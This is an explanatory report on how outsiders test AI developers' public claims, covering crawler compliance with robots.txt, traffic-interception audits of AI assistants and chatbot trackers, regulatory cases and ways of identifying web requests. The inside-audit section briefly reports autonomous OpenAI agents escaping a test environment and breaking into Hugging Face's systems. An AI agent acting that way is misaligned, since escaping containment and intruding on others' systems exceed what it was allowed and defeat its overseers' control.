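# How outsiders check AI developers' claims about their own conduct

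## What AI developers claim about their conduct and what outsiders can observe

External measurement tests a company's public statements about its own conduct against observations that anyone outside the company could make without its records or cooperation. Website owners, academics, journalists and regulators use it on AI developers, which publish a lot about how they gather data and what they sell but seldom open their records. Most of the techniques are older than the current AI industry and come from web security, privacy research and audience measurement. They work only on statements that some possible observation would contradict, and many of developers' published statements need to be made more specific before they can be tested this way.

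### Claims about data, models and users

Developers make claims about the data they collect from the web and from the people who use their products. The most common is a promise about crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages automatically. Anthropic tells website owners that its bots "respect 'do not crawl' signals by honoring industry standard directives in robots.txt", a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers may and may not fetch. OpenAI states in its guidance for advertisers that "OpenAI crawlers respect these rules."

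Claims about deployment concern which model answers a customer. Businesses usually reach a model through an API, which sends prompts from their software to the developer's computers and returns the answers, and they choose the model by its name, or ID. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that "the underlying model remains constant for the lifetime of that ID". It excludes the shorter aliases that it offers for some older models. It also warns that the systems around the model, such as the router that directs requests and the classifiers that screen them, can change, which occasionally alters what customers see. OpenAI offers "snapshots", which let a customer fix a version so that "performance and behavior remain consistent". But the list of snapshots and aliases in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has one undated entry, `gpt-6-astra`, and doesn't make clear whether that name is a snapshot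 or an alias that could later point to a different version.

AI developers make claims about how many people use their products. "Our models now reach more than one billion active users," OpenAI wrote in a July 2026 blog post quoted by CTV News. That sentence gives no time period, and weekly and monthly counts of the same audience can differ widely. Elsewhere OpenAI has written that its weekly and daily figures "continue to produce all-time highs". In December the Chinese news site DoNews, in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI now put ChatGPT's weekly users above 1.2 billion. OpenAI's own research acknowledges that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

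### What happens when a program requests a web page

The program first looks up the numerical internet address of the site's server. It opens a connection and sends a short message with the path of the page it wants and a user agent, the name that the program gives itself. The server answers with a status code (200 for success, 403 for a refusal, 404 for a missing page) and, if all is well, the page. Most servers also write a line to a log. An invented example:

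```
203.0.113.7 [12/Nov/2026:09:14:02] "GET /archive/essay.html" 200 "ExampleBot/0.1"
```

The line lists, from left to right, the sender's address, the time, the path, the status code and the user agent. The site's operator can use the address to look up the ASN (autonomous system number), which identifies the network it belongs to, such as a cloud provider's or a home broadband company's. The address is hard to fake because the server's reply has to arrive there. The user agent is free text, so any program can send the name ExampleBot. Google therefore advises site owners to check the user agent, the source address and the host name that a reverse lookup of the address returns. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the addresses their crawlers use. The log doesn't record what the sender did with the page afterwards.

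### How robots.txt works

Martijn Koster, then at the British software company Nexor, proposed the file in 1994 after badly behaved robots had swamped web servers. It remained an informal convention until September 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a specification, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining robots.txt*, recounts. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, define a file made of groups. Each group opens with the name of one or more crawlers, and the rules for them follow:

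```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/public/
```

A crawler uses the group that names it, or the `*` group if none does. ExampleBot is therefore allowed to fetch pages under `/drafts/`, even though the first group seems to bar all crawlers from them. When rules within a group conflict, the one with the longest matching path applies, so ExampleBot is allowed to fetch `/archive/public/map.html` but not `/archive/essay.html`. If this file was in force when the server wrote the log line above, and the request really came from ExampleBot, that line records a breach.

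The specification also covers failed requests for robots.txt. If the site returns a code in the 400s, the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If it returns a server error in the 500s, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed. So if an operator's block returns a 403 even for robots.txt, the standard allows the crawler to fetch every page. Anthropic warns site owners that blocking its IP addresses interferes with its reading of the file. Crawlers may keep a copy of the file but should not rely on it for more than 24 hours, unless the site has become unreachable.

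Compliance is voluntary. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advise anyone who needs real protection to use passwords or a similar measure.

### Training crawlers, search crawlers and user-triggered fetchers

AI developers send out programs under different names for different purposes, and make different promises about each. Training crawlers gather pages that may go into a model's training data. Search crawlers build an index that a chatbot can later use to find sources. User-triggered fetchers retrieve a page when someone asks about it.

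| Developer | Training | Search | User-triggered | Does the last obey robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | Rules "may not apply" |
| Perplexity | none named | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User | Generally no |
| Google | no separate crawler | Googlebot | many, including Google-Agent | Generally no |

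Search Engine Journal compares the first three companies. Google says its fetcher is exempt from robots.txt because a user asked for the page, which treats the fetcher as something like a browser. But the site owner's server has sent the page either way, and a company can change its promise about when it will request one. OpenAI used to list ChatGPT-User among the agents that robots.txt controls, but it removed that wording on December 9, 2025, as PPC Land reported. A ChatGPT-User request for a page closed by robots.txt would have contradicted OpenAI's documentation in November 2025 but not after the change. Anyone testing such a promise therefore needs a dated copy of it as well as a server log.

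The names are also a less reliable guide than the table suggests. Where a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI says that it may use a single crawl for both purposes, so the site's owner can't tell from the name in the log how the crawl was used. Anthropic's promise about crawlers doesn't cover the browsers that it hosts for Claude. Published lists can also lag behind practice. Google's *Changelog* for November 23, 2026 adds a dozen user agents, including GoogleDocs and Google-Calendar-Importer. It explains that these "are not new" and that site owners had been asking about them, so an unfamiliar Google agent in an older log may have been genuine.

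### Where outsiders can stand

The simplest vantage point for an outsider is their own web server. They can see every request to the site and change robots.txt to test how crawlers respond. The server's log doesn't show requests to other sites, or whether a developer got copies of the pages elsewhere, such as from a licensed archive or a public dataset. A crawler that gives a false name and comes from an unfamiliar address looks like any other visitor.

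Observers can use a phone or laptop they control to see what data an AI app or browser extension sends to the company. Encryption hides this data from strangers, but the device's owner can often install a certificate that lets a recording program read it. Observers can't see whether the company stores the data, shares it or trains on it after it reaches the company's servers.

Anyone with an account can send queries to a hosted model and study the answers, their speed and sometimes the probabilities that the model assigned to each word. An observer who repeats the same prompts over months may notice a change in behaviour. Anthropic tells customers that if behaviour shifts under a fixed model ID, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update, but an outsider will struggle to distinguish such an update from a change of model using the answers alone.

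For questions of scale, outsiders depend on panels and networks that others run. A panel is a group of people who let a research firm record what they do online. Its members may differ from the general population, and a panel that records web browsing will miss mobile apps and API traffic. A large network operator can compare a crawler's behaviour across far more sites than any academic could set up, though only among its own customers. Rijo reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, said in September 2025 that it was managing the robots.txt files of over 3.8 million domains. Cloudflare also sells tools for blocking bots, which gives it an interest in the findings, and outsiders see only what it releases.

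### Making a claim testable

To test the claim "our crawler respects robots.txt", an outsider has to settle which crawlers it covers, which rules count, how soon the crawler must follow a change to the file, and whether the claim extends to data the developer buys.

OpenAI's pages are inconsistent on some of these points. In its guidance for advertisers, OpenAI refers to its crawlers in general and says that on a disallowed site "crawling will stop immediately". On its crawler page, it exempts ChatGPT-User and allows about 24 hours for its search systems to adjust. If a search crawler returned three hours after a site disallowed it, that would contradict the advertiser guidance, at least on a plain reading, but not the crawler page. A tester can partly resolve this by checking when the crawler itself fetches robots.txt, since it has the new rules from then on. OpenAI sometimes adds a marker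 to the user agent when it fetches that file, which makes these visits easier to identify.

It is also not always clear which rules count. Some sites add a Crawl-delay line, which asks a crawler to pause between requests. Anthropic supports it. Google ignores it, which breaks no standard because the line is not part of RFC 9309. On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a shared signal against AI training. Search Engine World gives it as two lines, `User-Agent: __usage_ai-training` and `Disallow: /`. The user-agent name lets a site address every training use at once and does not belong to an actual crawler.

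Cooper (2026) notes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the proposed training opt-out signal is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF and does not cover search. Companies also apply the signal differently. Google's version will also cover grounding, which is the use of web pages to support answers from its Gemini models, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Anthropic began recognising the signal on the day of the announcement, but a rule that names ClaudeBot takes precedence over it. OpenAI promised support only in "the coming months" in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. A company can honour the signal and still fetch a page for search, so a server log may not show that it complied.

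Bought data is where the published wording is thinnest. Anthropic writes that restricting ClaudeBot "signals" that a site's future material should stay out of its training datasets, and OpenAI writes that disallowing GPTBot "indicates" that the content should not go into training. Both sentences describe the site owner's wish. Neither commits the company to removing copies that arrive from a supplier. Applied to OpenAI, the claim comes apart like this:

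| Part | The claim, narrowed | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Which crawlers | GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot obey the file; ChatGPT-User may not | A request for a closed page under either bot's name, from an address on OpenAI's list |
| Which rules | Each bot follows the group that names it, or `*` if none does | A visit to a page that this group forbids; a page closed only under `*` does not count if the bot has its own group |
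| How soon | Within about 24 hours, for search | OAI-SearchBot still fetching a newly closed page two days later |
| Bought data | No clear promise | Nothing, as the wording stands |

A dated claim is easier to test. In a lawsuit filed in June 2025, Reddit alleged that Anthropic had accessed its platform more than 100,000 times after publicly saying it had stopped, PPC Land reported. If Reddit can show that the requests came from Anthropic, their timing would disprove Anthropic's statement.

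Such tests can err in two ways. A false positive is a report of a breach that didn't happen, for example because an impostor used GPTBot's name or the tester applied the wrong group of rules. A false negative is a breach that the test misses, perhaps because the crawler used another name. People easily confuse the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent cases that a test flags, with the share of flagged cases that are innocent. Suppose that 10 crawlers out of 100 break the rules, and that a test catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 8 offenders and, on average, 4.5 of the 90 innocent crawlers. About 36% of the flagged crawlers would then be innocent, and that share rises as real breaches become rarer.

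### Audits with inside access

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, developed the idea that AI developers should make statements others can check. It examined how developers could support their claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy with evidence, and recommended third-party audits among other measures. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue for much greater access to companies' internal information. They define a frontier AI audit as verification "based on deep, secure access to non-public information", including model internals, governance records and interviews with staff. They call assessments based on public information and public products "valuable but insufficient", because outsiders rarely learn the exact conditions of a company's tests or whether it withheld bad results.

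They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches current best practice, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible. Their case is strong for internal matters, such as information security or the company's own use of an unreleased model. It is weaker for a crawler's visits to a website, because the site's own log is direct evidence and the company's records would mainly help confirm who sent the request.

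Companies also set the terms of inside access. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe these limits in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, then measure how much auditors benefit from access by training small neural networks to act as auditors with different amounts of it.

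Goyal and colleagues ran two experiments on small classifiers that they had trained themselves. For estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, more queries and more computing power helped more than access to the model's internals, which is encouraging for outsiders. Access to the internals was decisive, however, for detecting whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The size of the effect may not carry over to commercial language models, but an outsider with only an API is still at a disadvantage without that access.

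## Recording what software sends: web privacy censuses and audits of AI assistants

By the early 2010s, privacy researchers were routinely recording the data that websites collect from a visitor's device. They have since applied the method to smart speakers, browser assistants and chatbots. A recording can prove that a company received certain data, sometimes down to the exact words a user typed. Researchers have to use other signs, such as the ads the user sees later, to infer what the company did with the data.

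### The web privacy census

A web privacy census is a repeated survey of tracking on many websites. Researchers choose a sample, usually the most visited sites in a public ranking, and write a program that visits each site in an instrumented browser, a real browser modified to log its activity. The log contains the requests the browser sends, the scripts that run on the page, and the cookies. A cookie is a short piece of text that a server stores in the browser, which sends it back with later requests. If the cookie contains a unique number, the server can recognise the browser when it returns.

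The researchers then sort the requests into first-party, which go to the site in the address bar, and third-party, which go anywhere else. Software can do this by comparing domain names, but a company may own many domains (doubleclick.net, for example, belongs to Google), so researchers also keep a list of who owns which domains. They compare the results with the sites' privacy policies and later repeat the crawl to see what has changed.

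Altaweel, Good and Hoofnagle surveyed the 100, 1,000 and 25,000 most popular websites for *Web Privacy Census* (2015). They first ran the census in 2011 and repeated it in 2012, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Web Privacy Census Updated*. In 2015, a person who opened only the homepages of the top 100 sites would have collected over 6,000 cookies, 83% of them from third parties. Google's tracking infrastructure was on 92 of those sites and on 923 of the top 1,000.

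In January 2016, *Online Tracking* (Englehardt and Narayanan, 2016) extended the method to the top 1 million sites using OpenWPM, a tool that automates a full browser. The crawl made over 90 million requests and took 15 types of measurement on each site, including checks for cookies, for fingerprinting scripts, which recognise a browser by its technical traits, and for "cookie syncing", in which companies exchange the identifiers they have given to the same browser. More than 81,000 third parties appeared on at least two sites, but only 123 appeared on more than 1% of sites, according to Privacy International's summary, *The Princeton Web Census*. Only Google, Facebook and Twitter appeared on more than 10%. Testing the promises of a few companies would therefore cover much of the tracking that an ordinary user encountered.

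More recent censuses are designed around specific laws. *PrivAudit* (2026) compares websites' practices with California's consumer privacy law, using a clean browser session for each privacy setting. One setting blocks third-party cookies, and another sends Global Privacy Control, a signal that tells a site not to sell or share the visitor's data. Businesses covered by the law must honour this signal. The law doesn't regulate setting cookies as such, so a cookie that appears despite the signal suggests a breach but doesn't prove that anyone sold data.

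### Google's promise to Safari users

A census exposes a false statement only if a company has promised something that the recorded traffic would contradict. Google had made such a promise to users of Apple's Safari browser, which blocked third-party cookies by default. Google offered a plugin for opting out of its advertising cookie, but not for Safari. On its help page, Google told Safari users that the default setting "effectively accomplished the same thing as setting the opt-out cookie", according to a screenshot published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

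Jonathan Mayer, who was studying for a doctorate in computer science and a law degree at Stanford, published his measurements on his blog in February 2012. Web Policy's *Safari Trackers* (2012) explains that Safari's block had exceptions. A third party could set a cookie if the browser was submitting a form to it, or if the browser already held one of its cookies. Google's ads used both exceptions:

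1. An ad loaded a hidden frame from Google's DoubleClick domain. The frame sent the browser to google.com, which checked whether the user was logged in, and then back to DoubleClick.
2. In other browsers, DoubleClick's server then simply set a temporary cookie, which Google used to personalise ads.
3. In Safari, the server instead returned a page with an empty form and a script that submitted it without any action by the user. Safari treated this as a form submission and accepted the temporary cookie.
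4. DoubleClick now had a cookie in the browser, so Safari let it set others, including the advertising cookie that Google had said Safari would block.

Mayer sent requests under 400 different user agents to confirm that Google's server treated Safari as a special case. He also crawled the homepages of the 500 most popular US sites and found the mechanism on 39, probably an underestimate because many sites show fewer ads on their homepages. After browsing the New York Times in a fresh copy of Safari, he checked Google's ad preferences page and saw that Google had begun to list his interests. This confirmed that Google was using the cookie for tracking, which the cookie's presence alone wouldn't have shown.

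A separate test for the Wall Street Journal found that ads on 22 of the top 100 websites installed Google's tracking code on a computer, and ads on 23 installed it on an iPhone, KQED reported. Google's spokesperson Rachel Whetstone replied that the newspaper "mischaracterizes what happened and why", according to TechNewsWorld. In a follow-up post, Mayer (2012) tried to clear up the confusion by separating Google's use of account information to personalise ads from its circumvention of Safari's block, the subject of Google's promise.

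In August 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million and disable the cookies to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had misrepresented its tracking to Safari users. A federal court approved the settlement that November. The penalty was so large in large part because the FTC charged Google with breaking an earlier order not to misrepresent users' control over their data. Google had accepted that order in October 2011 to settle a case about its social network Buzz. The commissioners also relied on their own staff's investigation. One of the five dissented because Google admitted no liability.

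Mayer had caught three other advertising companies getting around Safari's block, including Vibrant Media, which used a file named `safari.jsp`. But the FTC's case depended on what Google had told its users on a help page. Without that page, the same recording would still have shown a questionable practice, but it would not have shown that Google broke a promise.

### Smart speakers and test personas

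The Safari case was unusually easy to observe because the cookie sat in the tester's own browser. A smart speaker is harder to observe because it is a closed device and its traffic is encrypted. Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, could see which servers Amazon's Echo contacted but not what it sent them. To find out how Amazon used the data, they created test personas, which are invented users with new accounts and controlled histories. If two personas differ in only one respect and then see different ads, that one respect is the likely cause.

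Iqbal and colleagues set up nine personas with different interests, such as fashion, pets or dating. Each had its own Echo, Amazon account, browser profile and internet address. For each persona, they installed the 50 most reviewed skills (Amazon's name for Echo apps) in its category and used a computer to speak the commands to the device. A tenth persona, the control, had an Echo but used no skills. A Raspberry Pi computer acted as the router and recorded where the traffic went.

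Of the 450 skills, four failed to load. The other 446 all contacted Amazon, and 31 contacted third parties, some of them advertising and tracking services. Most of the skills' traffic therefore passed through Amazon, and nobody outside the company could follow it further.

To see if the data affected advertising, the researchers visited websites that hold ad auctions inside the visitor's browser, where anyone can read the bids. Installing skills made no clear difference to the bids. After the personas had used the skills, each one's median bid was 1.9 to 5.2 times the control's, and the difference was statistically significant for six of the nine after correction for multiple comparisons. The study's best-known figure, bids up to 30 times higher, compares the health and fitness persona's highest bids with the control's average. That persona's bids were not significantly higher overall, so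 the six significant results are better evidence than that figure.

Iqbal and colleagues also asked Amazon for the data it held on each account, as any customer can. Amazon's files listed fashion among the interests of the fashion persona, and home and kitchen products for the smart home persona. For six of the nine interest personas, the files listed no inferred interests. The files are stronger evidence than the bids because they are Amazon's own record of its inferences. They concern the log of which skills a person installed and used, and don't show that Amazon used voice recordings for advertising. Amazon's policies hadn't clearly mentioned these inferences before the researchers made them public.

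It is harder to tell whether Amazon shared the data. The team found 41 advertisers syncing their cookies with Amazon, and those advertisers tended to bid more than others. If Amazon had given them information about the personas, that would explain the higher bids, but the researchers could not have observed any such exchange because it would have happened between servers.

### Intercepting the traffic of browser assistants

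Laptops give researchers more control than smart speakers do. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) tested ten AI assistants that run as Chrome browser extensions. Each had between 30,000 and 4 million installations and could summarise a web page or answer questions about it in a sidebar.

The researchers read the encrypted traffic with mitmproxy, an open-source program that sits between the browser and the internet. They added mitmproxy's certificate to the list that Chrome trusts, which let mitmproxy decrypt Chrome's requests, save a copy, encrypt them again and send them on to the real server. The researchers started each experiment with an empty browser profile and, where the assistant allowed it, a new account.

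The team chose ten public websites, such as CNN and Wikipedia, and ten private ones, including a university health portal, an email account and the US tax authority's website. They logged in with their own accounts. On each site they asked the assistant to summarise the page and then to answer a question about it, for 200 tests in all.

Several assistants sent the contents of private pages to their own servers, including medical records and students' grades. Merlin also sent what the user had typed into forms, including a social security number entered on the tax site, and it passed users' questions to Google Analytics. Perplexity's assistant sent its server only the address of the page, and the server then tried to fetch the page itself. The server couldn't log in to the user's accounts, so it couldn't retrieve private pages.

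Two of the results bear directly on companies' statements:

- **Harpa** stated on its page in Chrome's extension store that "we do not collect or sell userdata". Vekaria and colleagues recorded it sending full page contents in all 20 settings, including health records and private messages. But its data disclosures, which they also tabulated, included personal information, web history and website content, so Harpa's statements were inconsistent even before anyone tested them.
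- **Perplexity** disclosed no data collection. Its extension did send users' questions to its server, as it has to in order to answer them. Whether the disclosure was false depends on whether "collect" includes data that a company processes but doesn't keep, and a recording of the traffic can't settle how long the company kept it.

Vekaria and colleagues also used the persona of a rich man from southern California, born in the 1980s, who liked horses. They revealed these five facts in different ways, such as searching Google or visiting relevant web pages. They then asked the assistant yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user was rich, first in the same browser tab and later in a new one. They ran each test three times and took the majority answer. A correct answer in the same tab may only mean that the assistant still had access to the conversation, so the new tab is a better test of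 whether the company had stored a profile.

When the facts came from searches, four assistants (ChatGPT for Google, Monica, Sider and an extension called Copilot) gave all five correctly, and still did so in the new tab. But in the control run, where the researchers revealed nothing, Monica and Sider also said that the user was born in the 1980s and liked equestrian sports. They gave exactly the same answers after the persona had browsed web pages, so the browsing test is no evidence that they profiled the user's age and interests, although Vekaria and colleagues describe these answers as consistent profiling. The questions themselves may have suggested the answers, or an old account may still have had some history on the company's server, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

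### Apps inside a chatbot

Mitmproxy can't record traffic that never passes through the user's device. OpenAI let outside developers publish customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and connect them to other services through "Actions". When a GPT uses an Action, the data goes from OpenAI's servers to the other service. For *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024), Yuhao Wu and colleagues therefore gathered GPTs and their Actions from OpenAI's store and third-party stores, and used a language model to classify the data that each Action collected.

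Wu and colleagues gathered 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions. Nearly half of the Actions collected five or more types of data, and a fifth collected more than ten. Some collected passwords, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. The researchers then had a language model compare the data collected with the privacy policies, and found that only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed what they collected. This method covers far more apps than anyone could test by hand, but the language model's mistakes in reading a policy or an Action affect the percentages.

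### Chatbots and advertising trackers

In 2026 two teams examined chatbots' own websites. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded the traffic in Chrome. They searched it for the prompt, the reply, the conversation's web address and the test user's name and email address. Trackers often disguise an email address by hashing it, which turns it into a string of characters. The same address always gives the same string, so a company can use the string to recognise a person across websites. The team therefore also searched for hashed, encoded and compressed versions of each item.

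Seventeen of the 20 chatbots shared information with at least one third party. Fifteen shared the conversation's address or identifier, which links events from the same chat but usually doesn't reveal the chat's subject. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from both the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a service that captures what appears on a page so that the site's operator can replay the visit later. The privacy policies of all three named some of the companies that received data, but not Clarity. Eight of the 20 chatbots had policies that described only categories of recipients, and it is hard to contradict those policies with a recording.

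For *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues tested 42 chatbots in May of that year, 17 of them for health, legal or educational questions. Twenty-one sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent users' prompts word for word. Each time a user entered a prompt, You.com sent Google an average of 92 requests containing it. ChatGPT's website sent conversation titles to Meta, and it sent Google the user's email address, either plain or hashed.

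The researchers used VisibleV8, a modified browser that records which script reads which part of a page, and found that much of this sharing was a side effect of ordinary web design. Chatbots typically give each conversation its own page, with a title that summarises the user's question. Tracking scripts routinely read page titles, such as the headlines on news sites, so on a chatbot they send the tracking company a summary of a private question. Even if the developer did not intend this, the recording contradicts any policy that says conversations stay private.

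For 15 of the 21 chatbots, one company received both the user's email address and the title or text of a conversation. In eight cases, the two arrived in the same request or with a shared identifier. In the other seven, the company would have had to match them by less certain means, such as the user's internet address. Bekos and colleagues didn't observe any company matching the two.

The teams tested many of the same products, but their results differ in places:

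| | Jazlan and colleagues | Bekos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Session recorded | One prompt, on an existing account | Sign-up, two prompts, switching between chats |
| Sent by DeepSeek | A conversation identifier | Conversation titles and the user's email |
| Sent by ChatOn | Text of the prompt and reply | Conversation titles and the user's email |
| Sent by SeaArt | Text of the prompt and reply | No title or prompt found |

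The length of the session probably explains much of the difference for DeepSeek. A chatbot writes a chat's title only after the first prompt, and a tracker may pick it up only when the user moves to another chat. For ChatOn and SeaArt, the teams' search methods may matter more. Jazlan and colleagues decompressed the data before searching it, which helps find text in session replay data. Bekos and colleagues counted only complete matches of a prompt or title. The sites could also have changed between the tests. An audit's finding that a chatbot sent nothing covers only the actions and forms of text it tested.

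### Agents that act for the user

A chatbot's website mostly receives what the user types, but an agent chooses what to send and to whom. *AudAgent* (2025) records the traffic between an agent running on the user's computer, the language model behind it and the outside tools it uses. It reconstructs the order of events and, while the agent is still working, flags any that conflict with the privacy policy.

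*SPILLage* (2026) extends the analysis from the messages web agents write to their actions, which can also give away information. If a user mentions a medical condition and asks an agent to buy vitamins, the agent might filter a pharmacy's website by that condition. The pharmacy would learn of the condition even if the agent never typed it into a message. An auditor would have to record clicks and page addresses as well as text, and decide which of them the task needed.

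Many agents also run on the developer's computers rather than the user's. A recording on the user's laptop then contains the data exchanged with the developer's servers, but not the agent's visits to other websites. An outsider who owns one of those websites can see the visits to it in its server log. For visits to sites they don't own, outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to show.

### DeepSeek's transfers from South Korea

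Regulators can combine traffic recordings with documents that outsiders can't get, as South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) did with DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose app launched there in January 2025. In April the PIPC announced that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without getting users' consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. According to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), the data sent to one of them, Volcano, included the text of users' prompts. Volcano is an affiliate of ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

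DeepSeek acknowledged the transfers to Volcano, saying that it used Volcano's cloud services to improve security and the user experience, and that Volcano operated separately from ByteDance. The regulator replied that these purposes didn't require sending whole prompts, and DeepSeek stopped doing so on April 10. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had also given the regulator documents about its overseas transfers during the investigation. The findings are only partly an example of external measurement, because a recording could have shown prompts going to a Volcano server, but DeepSeek's own explanation and documents made it much easier to establish why.

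The regulator estimated that the transfers affected around 1.5 million users, which may be too high. DeepSeek had about 50,000 users a day over roughly a month, and 50,000 multiplied by 30 is 1.5 million. If the regulator calculated it this way, it counted someone who used the app every day as 30 users.

The investigation also found that DeepSeek's privacy policy had overstated its data collection. The policy said that DeepSeek collected the patterns and rhythms of users' typing, which had caused alarm. DeepSeek told the regulator that it had never done so anywhere and had added the clause while still designing the service. It then removed the clause. Researchers who rely on privacy policies alone can therefore report data collection that didn't take place.

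The regulator recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano and find a legal basis for future transfers. DeepSeek published a Korean version of its policy on April 28, and downloads resumed, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. A year later, Bekos and colleagues recorded DeepSeek's website sending conversation titles and email addresses to ByteDance. This doesn't show that DeepSeek broke its commitments in South Korea, because the researchers tested the website from the eastern United States, and the Korean case concerned other data sent by the app. To check that, someone would have to repeat the test on the app from South Korea.

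### What a traffic recording misses

Interception works only if the software accepts the tester's certificate. Some mobile apps accept only certificates approved by their developer, a practice called certificate pinning, so they won't connect through a program like mitmproxy. A tester can sometimes modify the app to remove the check, but the modified app is no longer exactly what ordinary users have. Both chatbot audits covered only websites, so their results may not hold for the same companies' mobile apps.

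A different weakness of sorting traffic by domain is that it can miss data passed to another company through the developer's own server. Jazlan and colleagues found that Microsoft Copilot sent its Clarity data to an address on copilot.microsoft.com, and that ChatGPT sent data with fields used by the analytics companies Datadog and Statsig to an address on chatgpt.com. A simple census would count both as first-party traffic. Microsoft owns Clarity, so Copilot's data may never have left the company. The recording can't show whether OpenAI's server passed on any of the ChatGPT data.

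Results also depend on who appears to be visiting. Bekos and colleagues accepted every cookie prompt and visited only from one region of the United States, so a European who refused cookies might get different results. They found that 24% of requests went to trackers with a Gmail account, compared with 19% with another address, but they ran only one session per setting, so the difference could be due to chance. Jazlan and colleagues used Chrome because, unlike Safari and Firefox, it didn't block trackers. People who use Safari or Firefox may therefore send less data.

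Websites can treat automated visitors differently from people, either to stop bots or to mislead auditors. Bekos and colleagues operated the chatbots by hand to stay close to a real user's experience, but this limits how many sites a team can cover. Iqbal and colleagues automated their visits but used a visible browser window and paused for 10 to 30 seconds between pages. *PrivAudit* uses a browser without a visible window, which is faster but easier for websites to detect as automated.

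Sites may even change during a study. Bekos and colleagues recorded trackers on ChatGPT and Grok, but both sites removed them before the second part of the experiment, so the team couldn't trace how they had worked. Anyone who visited the sites afterwards would not have found the trackers, although the original result was correct. Testers therefore need to keep their dated recordings.

The largest gap in these recordings is what happens to data after it reaches the company's server. If a user opts out of having their chats used for training, the browser still has to send each prompt to get an answer, and the request may look exactly the same as before. An outsider can check that the setting exists and that the app remembers it, but can't tell from the recording whether the company later leaves the chat out of its training data or deletes it on time.

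Jazlan and colleagues tested private modes on the chatbots that offered them and found that no prompts, names or email addresses reached third parties. The notices shown when a private chat opens mostly cover how long the company keeps the chat, whether it trains on it, and whether it uses it to personalise later answers. The researchers had confirmed a benefit that the companies hadn't clearly promised, but they hadn't checked the promises in the notices, which concern what happens on the companies' servers.

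## Identifying who sent a web request

Researchers who record traffic on their own laptop know which program sent it, but a website's owner has to infer the sender from the IP address, any name included in the request, and technical traits of the software. Verifying crawlers' names helps the owner avoid blaming a company for an impostor's requests, but it won't detect a company's crawler that sends no name or identifies itself as Chrome.

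### User agents

The quickest but weakest check is to compare the user agent in the log with the names that developers publish. Requests from "GPTBot" aren't evidence against OpenAI until something else confirms the sender, because any sender can use that name. A crawler can also use a browser's name, as Cloudflare has accused Perplexity's crawler of doing.

Many AI tools are hard to recognise even though nobody is trying to deceive the site. Borysenko (2026), in *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, asked nine coding agents and six chat assistants to fetch a page from a test website, three times each. The six assistants all sent a name linked to their provider or product, such as Claude-User, though Gemini's was just "Google". Of the coding agents, only Aider and GitHub Copilot included something that identified the product. The other seven sent these names:

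| Coding agent | Name in the server log | What the name normally refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `axios/1.8.4` | A code library for web requests |
| Cline and Junie | `curl/8.4.0` | A command-line download tool |
| Cursor | `got` | Another library for web requests |
| Antigravity | `Go-http-client/2.0` | The default in the Go programming language |
| Windsurf | `colly` | A library for scraping websites |
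| OpenCode | Chrome's user agent | An ordinary browser |

A site owner who searched this log for "Claude" would find Anthropic's chat assistant but not its coding agent. Coding agents also tend to run on the customer's own computer, so their requests come from the customer's address. The names didn't change across the three trials. However, Borysenko tested only one site, in February and March 2026, and developers can change a user agent with any new release.

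### Addresses, host names and networks

Checking the source address against the developer's published list is a stronger test, because an impostor would need to control an address on the list. But the test is less reliable when the developer rents cloud computers. Meunier and Major (2026), engineers at Cloudflare and Google, note in their draft standard *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that the cloud company also lists those computers' addresses as its own. Little ties the addresses to the developer. If the developer gives up a machine and forgets to update its list, the next customer to rent that address will pass the check.

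A genuine address also doesn't show who wanted the page. Anyone can ask a chatbot to open a link, and the request will then come from the developer's real fetcher.

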